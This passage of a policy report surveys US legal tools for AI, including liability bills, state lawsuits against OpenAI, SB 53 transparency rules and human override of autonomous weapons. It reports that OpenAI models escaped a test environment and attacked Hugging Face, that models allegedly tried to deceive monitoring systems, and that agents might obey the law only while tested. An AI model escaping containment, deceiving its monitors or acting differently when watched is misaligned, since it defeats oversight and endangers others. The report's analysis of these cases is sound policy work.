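3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC has already applied this test to AI. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Customers could not easily avoid the system because they didn't know about it. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years. Because the test is flexible, enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, after deciding that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements.

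Courts also expect FTC orders to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a "reasonable" data security program, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason.

State attorneys general have relied more on deception claims, which can be easier to prove because they mostly require comparing a company's promises with what it did. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A company that promised nothing would be harder to sue this way.

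California's suit of November 16 goes further, because it concerns how OpenAI tests its models. In July OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. California alleges that inadequate safeguards made OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public safety. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up related profits. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

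That response would be risky under the fourth test. The general duty clause of workplace safety law, 29 U.S.C. 654, requires employers to provide workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Read literally, this is nearly a ban on harm. A federal appeals court narrowed it in 1973, in a case about a foreman who died while riding on the outside of a construction vehicle. The court held that Congress had meant the duty to be achievable, so the government had to identify what the employer should have done and show that it was feasible and likely to help. The government must now prove four things: a hazard existed, the employer or its industry recognized it, it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and a feasible measure would have eliminated or materially reduced it.

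A similar clause for AI might require developers to operate their models free from recognized hazards of the same severity. If every major laboratory has identified a problem, a regulator could easily prove that the industry recognized it. Proving that a fix is feasible would be harder, since nobody may yet have a reliable one. But a developer probably couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that the danger is inherent in its business. SeaWorld made that argument after a killer whale drowned a trainer, but in 2014 the same appeals court upheld a citation that called for barriers or more distance between trainers and whales. A comparable measure for AI might be keeping a model off the internet during testing.

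Like other standards, a general duty can keep up with a fast-changing industry, but it is weaker against hazards nobody has seen before. Penalties would also need to be much larger than those in workplace law, where the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025.

### Three drafts

The AI LEAD Act would write product liability for AI into federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

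Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* settles whether AI is a product by defining every AI system as one. An injured person could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it took "all possible care". To prove careless design, a plaintiff would generally have to identify a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, much as Ramakrishnan recommends. Harm includes financial loss and emotional distress, so the customer defrauded by an AI sales agent could sue.

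The AI LEAD Act would require courts to treat a system that violates an applicable safety statute as defective with respect to the risks that the statute addresses. This clause would matter a great deal for the other principles. If Congress separately required a shutdown capability, for example, a developer without one would face damages claims from anyone whom a working off-switch would have protected, as well as any fine under the shutdown law. Complying with a safety statute would help a developer's defense but would not guarantee that it wins.

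The bill has drafting problems. Its definition of an AI system covers software that uses any "computational methods" to help with decisions, which could include a spreadsheet. It would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before enactment, and the National Law Review notes that this raises questions of fairness and due process. Its design test applies to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", so Hugging Face might struggle to use it against a model that OpenAI was still testing and had not released.

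The Future of Life Institute published a narrower model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute summarizes the bill as covering models trained with 10^26 operations, but the text also covers any company that develops or controls a general-purpose model capable of causing death or serious injury without meaningful human control. The bill could therefore apply to the many recent models trained with less computation.

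The most original part of the bill makes human control a factor in deciding whether a model is defective. A court would have to consider whether a person could have understood, directed and overridden the model well enough to prevent the harm. What counts as adequate control depends on how independently the model works. If the model acts under a person's direction, adequate control might mean that the person approves each action. A model that works under supervision needs live monitoring and a way to intervene, and one that operates on its own within set limits needs ongoing monitoring and a way to modify or halt it. A control that nobody could realistically use in time would not by itself protect the developer from liability.

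This gives the override and shutdown principles some legal force without a regulator. A future plaintiff could use the lack of an off-switch as an argument against a developer, even though the bill doesn't require one. Developers would also have to keep records for six years, including records of who had the authority to shut a model down. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume the facts least favorable to the developer on that point.

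The Future of Life Institute (2026) also offers states a stricter companion bill, which would impose strict liability. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards, and argues that victims cannot prove a defect when the evidence is inside a laboratory. Ramakrishnan objects that under strict liability developers would pay for the harm their models cause but would not collect all of the benefits. They might then withhold capabilities that do more good than harm, such as tools for finding security flaws.

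Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, would let judges define unacceptable harm. In his draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball (2025) calls tort law better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure". The bill creates no new right to sue but adds disclosure requirements. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users would have to publish a document like OpenAI's Model Spec if minors might use their products. Developers that had spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework, which must cover whether and how they can promptly shut down hosted copies of a model.

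These documents could help plaintiffs, as the Wan lawsuit illustrates. They might also make companies more cautious about what they put in writing, although Ball's long list of required contents would limit that. The draft treats a failure to publish as an unfair or deceptive practice, so the FTC could enforce the requirement without applying the three-part test. In return, states would lose the power for three years to impose certain new obligations on AI developers.

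### Who owes the duty?

Lawmakers have begun to stop companies from blaming the AI itself. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would do the same in other states. The developer, the deployer or the user could still be held responsible.

Durbin and Hawley put most of the liability on developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be liable in place of a developer that was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. An American company that runs a Chinese open-weight model might therefore pay for defects it had no part in creating. That would protect victims, but it could also make some free models expensive to use.

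Tsalidis would instead let an injured person recover from any developer, distributor or deployer that was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold the company responsible. The companies could then divide the damages among themselves, but contracts that make a smaller company cover the frontier developer's share would be void. Under Ball's draft, courts would consider who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. For an open-weight model, whoever runs it will usually have that control.

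Control is a sensible starting point for deciding who owes the duty, but it should include control over design. A hospital that connects a model to its medication orders knows things about its patients that the developer doesn't, but it cannot retrain the model and may never have seen the developer's safety tests. A rule based only on who operates the system would place too little responsibility on the developer.

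### Could an AI agent owe a duty?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves. It defines agents as AI systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. The law would require companies to design these agents to refuse to break the law, even when the user orders them to. Unlike Asimov's robots, the agents would read statutes and court decisions as a lawyer does, so nobody would need to translate the law into code.

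"Law-Following AI" warns of "AI henchmen", agents that obey the law only when it suits the person they serve. It compares a henchman to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. Ordinary liability may discourage many of a henchman's crimes, but not those it expects to get away with. The paper argues that the case for designing agents to obey the law is strongest in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits and where a human employee might refuse an unlawful order. Anyone deploying an agent there might first have to show that it follows the law.

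One objection is that duties belong to people, as Balkin argued about robots. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law has already given duties to artificial entities, most obviously corporations, and that an agent can have duties without having rights. But the proposal may not need to give AI agents duties. A statute could instead require developers to build agents that refuse to commit serious crimes, and punish developers who don't. This would achieve much of the same result while keeping the duty on developers, whom courts can fine.

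Another objection is that the law is too vast and uncertain for an agent to obey all of it. *Law-Following AI* gives priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law rather than requiring agents to obey every law, and it is open to letting them take some legal risks. A reader of O'Keefe's earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, argued that the idea is redundant, because an AI that did what people wanted would follow any obviously good law anyway. *Law-Following AI* answers this partly by appealing to legitimacy, since elected legislatures make laws, while a company chooses what else its model should value. An agent that does what its user wants may also be useful to a corrupt official.

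The most serious doubt is whether developers have the technical means to make AI agents keep obeying the law. An agent might follow the law while being tested and break it once supervision weakens. Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises this doubt in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, while finding the idea of duties without personhood legally workable. California's complaint against OpenAI similarly alleges that the company's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but an instruction does not guarantee compliance. A demonstration before deployment would be weak evidence if the agent could tell it was being tested.

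An agent that refuses orders is also in tension with the principle that humans should be able to override AI. A statute could reconcile the two by allowing an agent to refuse to act but forbidding it to resist being stopped. An official could then switch off an agent that refused an unlawful order, but could not make it carry out the order.

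## How would a statute protect rights and require transparency?

A statute could protect people's rights by applying existing civil rights law to decisions that involve AI or by creating new rights. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes cover housing and credit. None of these laws exempts software, so an employer that screens applicants with a biased model can be liable just as if it had used a biased written test.

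Intent is hard to prove when a model picked up its bias from past hiring data and nobody chose it. Title VII also lets plaintiffs win without proving intent if a neutral-looking practice excludes a much larger share of one group than of another and the employer can't justify it. This is called disparate impact.

Suppose a company's software screens 400 white applicants and passes 200 of them to a recruiter, and screens 100 Black applicants and passes 30. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio of the second to the first is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact. Courts also ask whether the gap could be due to chance. This gap is about 3.6 standard deviations from zero, and courts tend to treat a gap of around two or more as meaningful. At a company with a tenth as many applicants and the same selection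 rates, the figure would be only about 1.1, so the rejected applicants might have no case.

An employer can still defend the software as job-related and necessary for its business. The plaintiff can respond by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available. The ACLU of Oregon points out that companies may call their algorithms trade secrets and refuse to disclose them, and that some civil rights laws don't let individuals sue. Government enforcement has weakened too, since President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

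Software developers' liability is less certain, because Title VII mainly regulates employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

A bill in Congress would create new rights and explicitly cover developers. Senator Ed Markey and other members of Congress reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act in December 2025, the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2025) reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) would bar developers and deployers from selling or using an algorithm in a way that causes or contributes to a disparate impact in areas such as jobs, education, housing, health care, credit, insurance, policing and elections.

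The bill covers software that merely "facilitates human decision making", so a company couldn't escape the bill by having a person sign off on the result, a defense the Department of Homeland Security has used for some of its own tools. However, the bill defines a deployer as someone who uses an algorithm commercially, so a police department that buys a crime-prediction tool would probably not be one. The company that sold the tool would still be liable as the developer.

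As under Title VII, the company would have to justify a gap between groups, and would lose if an alternative could serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. But Title VII plaintiffs generally have to identify the practice that caused the gap. Under the bill, a court would by default analyze an algorithm as a whole, so the plaintiff in the hiring example would not have to identify which part of the model lowered Black applicants' scores.

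The bill also protects more traits than existing federal law, including income level and limited English proficiency. A bank whose credit model gives low-income borrowers lower scores would have to show that this is necessary. It probably could, since income affects repayment, but it would need the evidence ready.

Before releasing an algorithm, a developer would have to assess whether harm is plausible. If it is, the developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company. If it isn't, the developer must send a written explanation to the FTC. This gives the developer some room to avoid an audit, but the FTC would see its reasoning. *AI Civil Rights Act*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, argues for checks of this kind because people often don't know an algorithm has harmed them until it is too late to prevent it.

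The FTC, the states and private individuals could all enforce the act, which would also give people a right to appeal to a human. A version introduced in 2024 did not pass, and the current bill has the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The AI Civil Rights Act would hold even a careful company liable if its algorithm had an unjustified effect. Colorado's 2024 law was less strict. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it presumed that a company had done so if it completed certain steps, such as impact assessments. Only the state attorney general could sue under the law.

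Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked for revisions (National Law Review). Legislators delayed its start date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026 (law firm Lowenstein Sandler). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in federal court. A magistrate judge granted a joint motion to halt enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's planned request for an injunction, and legislators passed a replacement by 57–6 and 34–1 (LawFuel). Polis signed the replacement on May 14, so the 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

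Colorado's replacement AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies will no longer have to conduct impact assessments. When software "materially influences" an important decision about someone, companies will owe that person notice, an explanation, a chance to correct errors and human review. The attorney general must write disclosure rules by January 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The law takes effect that day unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In early December 2026, neither the original act nor its replacement was in force, though ordinary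 civil rights law still applied.

Colorado's experience suggests that a broad standard is politically fragile before it takes effect. It is poor evidence on whether courts can enforce one, because no court ever tried. Critics attacked the law's breadth, its burden on business and its uncertainty, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. The impact assessments added to the burden but reduced the uncertainty, because they gave companies a fairly definite way to comply. If legislators had removed them and kept the duty, companies would have known even less about what to do. Other pressures also contributed to the law's political weakness, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

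### Notices and explanations

Colorado's new law is mostly about transparency, which can mean at least three different duties. A company might have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, explain a decision about them, or publish its safety plans and incidents.

A duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI is a simple rule. California's "Adam's Law", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind children periodically during long conversations that they are talking to an AI, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. An inspector can check compliance by using the app. Notice matters more when people don't interact with the software directly, as is often the case in hiring, because applicants have no other way to learn that it is being used.

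Explanations are harder to require. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles people to specific reasons when a lender rejects them. A lender with a simple scoring formula can list the factors that lowered the score. A language model can also give a fluent reason for rejecting an application, but that reason may not be what determined its output. A statute could require accurate explanations, which would discourage companies from using models they can't explain, or it could accept plausible ones, which would be of little use to someone deciding whether to appeal. The AI Civil Rights Act postpones the choice and commissions a study.

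### Safety plans and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 came first, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations in SB 53.

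| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers; the framework and audit duties apply only to large ones |
| What they publish | Safety framework; a transparency report for each new model | Safety framework; a transparency report for each new model | Safety framework; a transparency report for each new model; a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
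| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
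| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Illinois's law, SB 315, goes the furthest of the three. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual audit as the main difference from the other two laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, according to Carahsoft, a government technology vendor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are in practice a national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states.

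None of the three requires a shutdown capability. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one, and critics attacked it partly for that reason, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the stricter ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

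These laws could still make a shutdown promise enforceable. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the developer will respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer writes in its framework that it can halt every copy of a model it hosts, and it can't, California could seek a penalty. But the developer may leave out that promise or drop it from a later version.

### The first year of SB 53

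The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It conceded that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

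The best systematic evidence concerns how companies revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. When developers had published some account of their revisions, those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes.

The figure was 30% on a more lenient count, which accepts a mention of the general kind of commitment. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them.

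SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no improvement after the law took effect. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones, although eight revisions are too few to isolate the law's effect. Zhu also relied heavily on AI models to classify the changes, and no other person independently checked the coding. In a June 2026 revision, xAI made 44 material changes without publishing any account of them, though Zhu does not accuse it of breaking the law.

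SB 53's reporting requirement did not cover the year's best-known incident. The state said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta fell outside the law too. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Late amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

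The public learned of the hack because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Fifteen states led by the Iowa Attorney General demanded answers from OpenAI, citing possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

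Developers send summaries to the state about the risks from models they use internally. These filings might reveal the most, but the same late amendments kept them confidential. Outsiders can therefore judge the published frameworks much better than they can judge what companies have told the government.

### Is disclosure just paperwork?

Critics argue that laws like SB 53 produce documents without making anyone safer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 secures only "disclosure of intent", when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check what companies do and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Small penalties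 add to the problem. Violations of AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, carry a penalty of at most $2,500 each, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that pursuing them can draw enforcement staff away from more harmful practices.

Defenders reply that publication lets the state enforce what was a voluntary promise. The law firm Freshfields notes that a large developer can face penalties for failing to follow its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) adds that SB 53 generates evidence for future laws while nobody is sure which rules would work. Published promises also give states more material for deception claims.

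SB 53 creates a legal duty, as its defenders say, but the company largely decides how demanding that duty is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework. As the OpenAI dispute illustrates, vague commitments are easier to defend, so a company that writes a specific framework takes on more legal risk than a competitor that writes a vague one. Legislators could reduce the incentive to write vague frameworks by setting minimum commitments that every framework must contain.

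Audits would address the lack of verification more directly. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to outside checks. California took a smaller step in September 2026 with two laws that set up standards for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But an Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. An auditor who reads only the current version would also miss any commitment that the developer had quietly weakened. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy would serve the same purpose. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but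 not for the largest.

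## When does US law require that a human can override an AI?

No general US law requires that a person be able to override an AI system, meaning to reject, change or stop a particular decision or action, but such duties exist for some uses. Civilian agencies must provide human oversight for their high-impact AI, Defense Department policy covers weapons, and a few state laws let people request human review of decisions about them. Most of these duties put a person in the process without establishing that the person could catch mistakes, which experiments suggest people often miss.

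### Weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the department's policy on autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

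Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person doesn't have to approve each shot, so a commander could study an area, judge that only enemy vehicles are likely to be there, and release a drone that then picks its own targets.

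The directive doesn't require a live override for every autonomous weapon either. Some are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive's definition of autonomous weapons also covers those without that feature. Every system needs an interface with clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Each system must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for more input. If a weapon loses contact, for example because an enemy jams a drone's radio link, it can't receive an order to stop, and safety depends on the limits people set before launch.

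Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles can skip this review, partly because a person may have only seconds to react. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't apply to cyber tools or unarmed platforms.

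Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving the human-judgment phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. CNAS (2023), a defense think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been very significant. A vague phrase also makes it easier for one policy to cover both a missile-defense gun and a drone that might spend hours searching. But "appropriate" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and the department that wants the weapon also decides what the standard means, usually out of public view.

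The directive is weak as law because it binds only the Defense Department, which can rewrite it. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that it doesn't cover the CIA, police forces or border agencies. Congress has so far mostly asked for information, through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver. Basumallik and colleagues suggest also requiring notice when a waiver lasts longer than the department predicted, since an open-ended waiver could otherwise go unexamined for years.

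The directive's current wording may not last. In May 2026 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told senators that it "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Pentagon was then asking to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion. On June 5 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. As of early December, no new version appears to be public.

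### Nuclear weapons

Congress has put a principle of human control over nuclear weapons into statute, though in soft language. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 declares it US policy that the use of AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The quoted provision is a statement of policy that requires no official to act and sets no consequence for ignoring it. The advocacy group Encode therefore overstated its effect when it said in a press release, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, that the measure ensures that final authorization stays under human control.

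Lawmakers had proposed stronger versions. In 2023, members of both parties introduced a bill to deny federal funds for any launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control", ExecutiveGov reported. The bill would have written into law a commitment from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In July 2024, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues submitted an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), to make it US policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use.

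The word "informing" would have made a considerable difference. The human-action principle in section 1638 concerns the execution of a decision, while AI may help with early warning. A president warned of incoming missiles might have only minutes to decide. If the warning came from a faulty model and nobody had time to check it, a human would still give the order, which would satisfy the statute's principle.

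### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Senate

In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth instructed the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports the Pentagon's reply that its guidelines already prohibited using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous decisions to kill. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ended its contract, and the company sued over the designation.

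Directive 3000.09 allows a weapon to select and attack targets without further human input if senior officials approve the system or waive the review. The directive therefore does not support the Pentagon's reported reply on weapons, and Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the government's own. A contractual limit like this also lasts only as long as the vendor insists on it and the government has no other supplier.

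Senators responded by trying to write limits into law. By March 11, Adam Schiff was drafting a bill on autonomous weapons and surveillance (Axios, *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, 2026). On March 17, Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without human authorization" (Office of Senator Slotkin, press release, 2026). The one-page summary *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) argues that some military decisions should stay with people regardless of how well an AI would make them.

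The bill's weapons clause is looser than the press release suggests. The press release's term, "authorization", suggests that a person must approve before the weapon kills. The bill prohibits lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate human judgment and supervision", according to a summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. "Appropriate human judgment" is already in the directive, and the added "supervision" could mean one operator watching 50 drones on a screen. González, a critic quoted in *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, called it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" military uses of AI.

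Other bills followed in June and July. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill (Defense One, *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026) would set up a clear chain of human accountability and keep AI out of nuclear targeting, which most of the other proposals do not address. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a weapon to give its operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to control it, and to keep records so that investigators could review an attack afterwards. In the House, Don Beyer and three colleagues proposed the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, which would require the department to identify each person responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating a use of force.

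The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of these ideas into its fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, which it finished drafting on June 10. Liang reports that the committee's text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, and that the Republican majority accepted it. Weapons would have to allow supervision and include ways for a person to intervene, end an attack or take manual control. The text would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it would also make it US policy to "maximize uses" of military AI.

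The Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, shows how hard the override principle is to draft. It would require a means for people "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended or illegal behavior". It also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons into Level 1, for those that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2, for those that pose moderate or high risk. These levels describe how dangerous a weapon is but don't specify what the human has to do, so an official who classified a weapon as Level 2 would still not know whether someone had to approve each target.

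The Coons–Reed bill also exempts some weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary of defense would first have to find, after a review, that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. Congress's defense committees would then have 30 days to object. An exempt weapon would need neither human supervision nor a means of deactivation. The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply, but with no operator watching, someone would have to exercise that judgment before launch. A slow or confused operator can make a weapon more dangerous, which is a real argument for the exemption. The committees' power to object is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't block executive action this way without passing a law.

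The House bill gives the Pentagon more freedom. It would order the department to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, within a year and to keep identifiable commanders responsible for the use of force. The new policy would be broader than the directive in that it would have to cover AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That could include a model that drafts a list of targets for an officer, which isn't an autonomous weapon but may have more influence on who is killed than the missile's own software.

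None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on July 22. The Senate bill has been stalled since July 14, when a vote to open debate failed 50–46, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027. Work would then restart under a Democratic majority, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee, so the override language may well return.

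### Infrastructure: Montana's two drafts

Montana nearly required private companies to provide for human override of AI. SB 212, Senator Daniel Zolnikov's *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025), mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing. As introduced, it also required "shutdown capabilities" for AI-controlled power plants, water systems and other critical facilities. Legislators removed that requirement before Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on April 16, 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

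| | SB 212 as introduced | SB 212 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical facility | Only "critical" AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
| Override | The deployer must be able to disable AI control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No requirement |
| Planning | A policy with a fallback mechanism, which the deployer must test and review every year | A "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework; no required fallback or test |
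| When the policy is due | No separate date | After the deployer puts the system into use |

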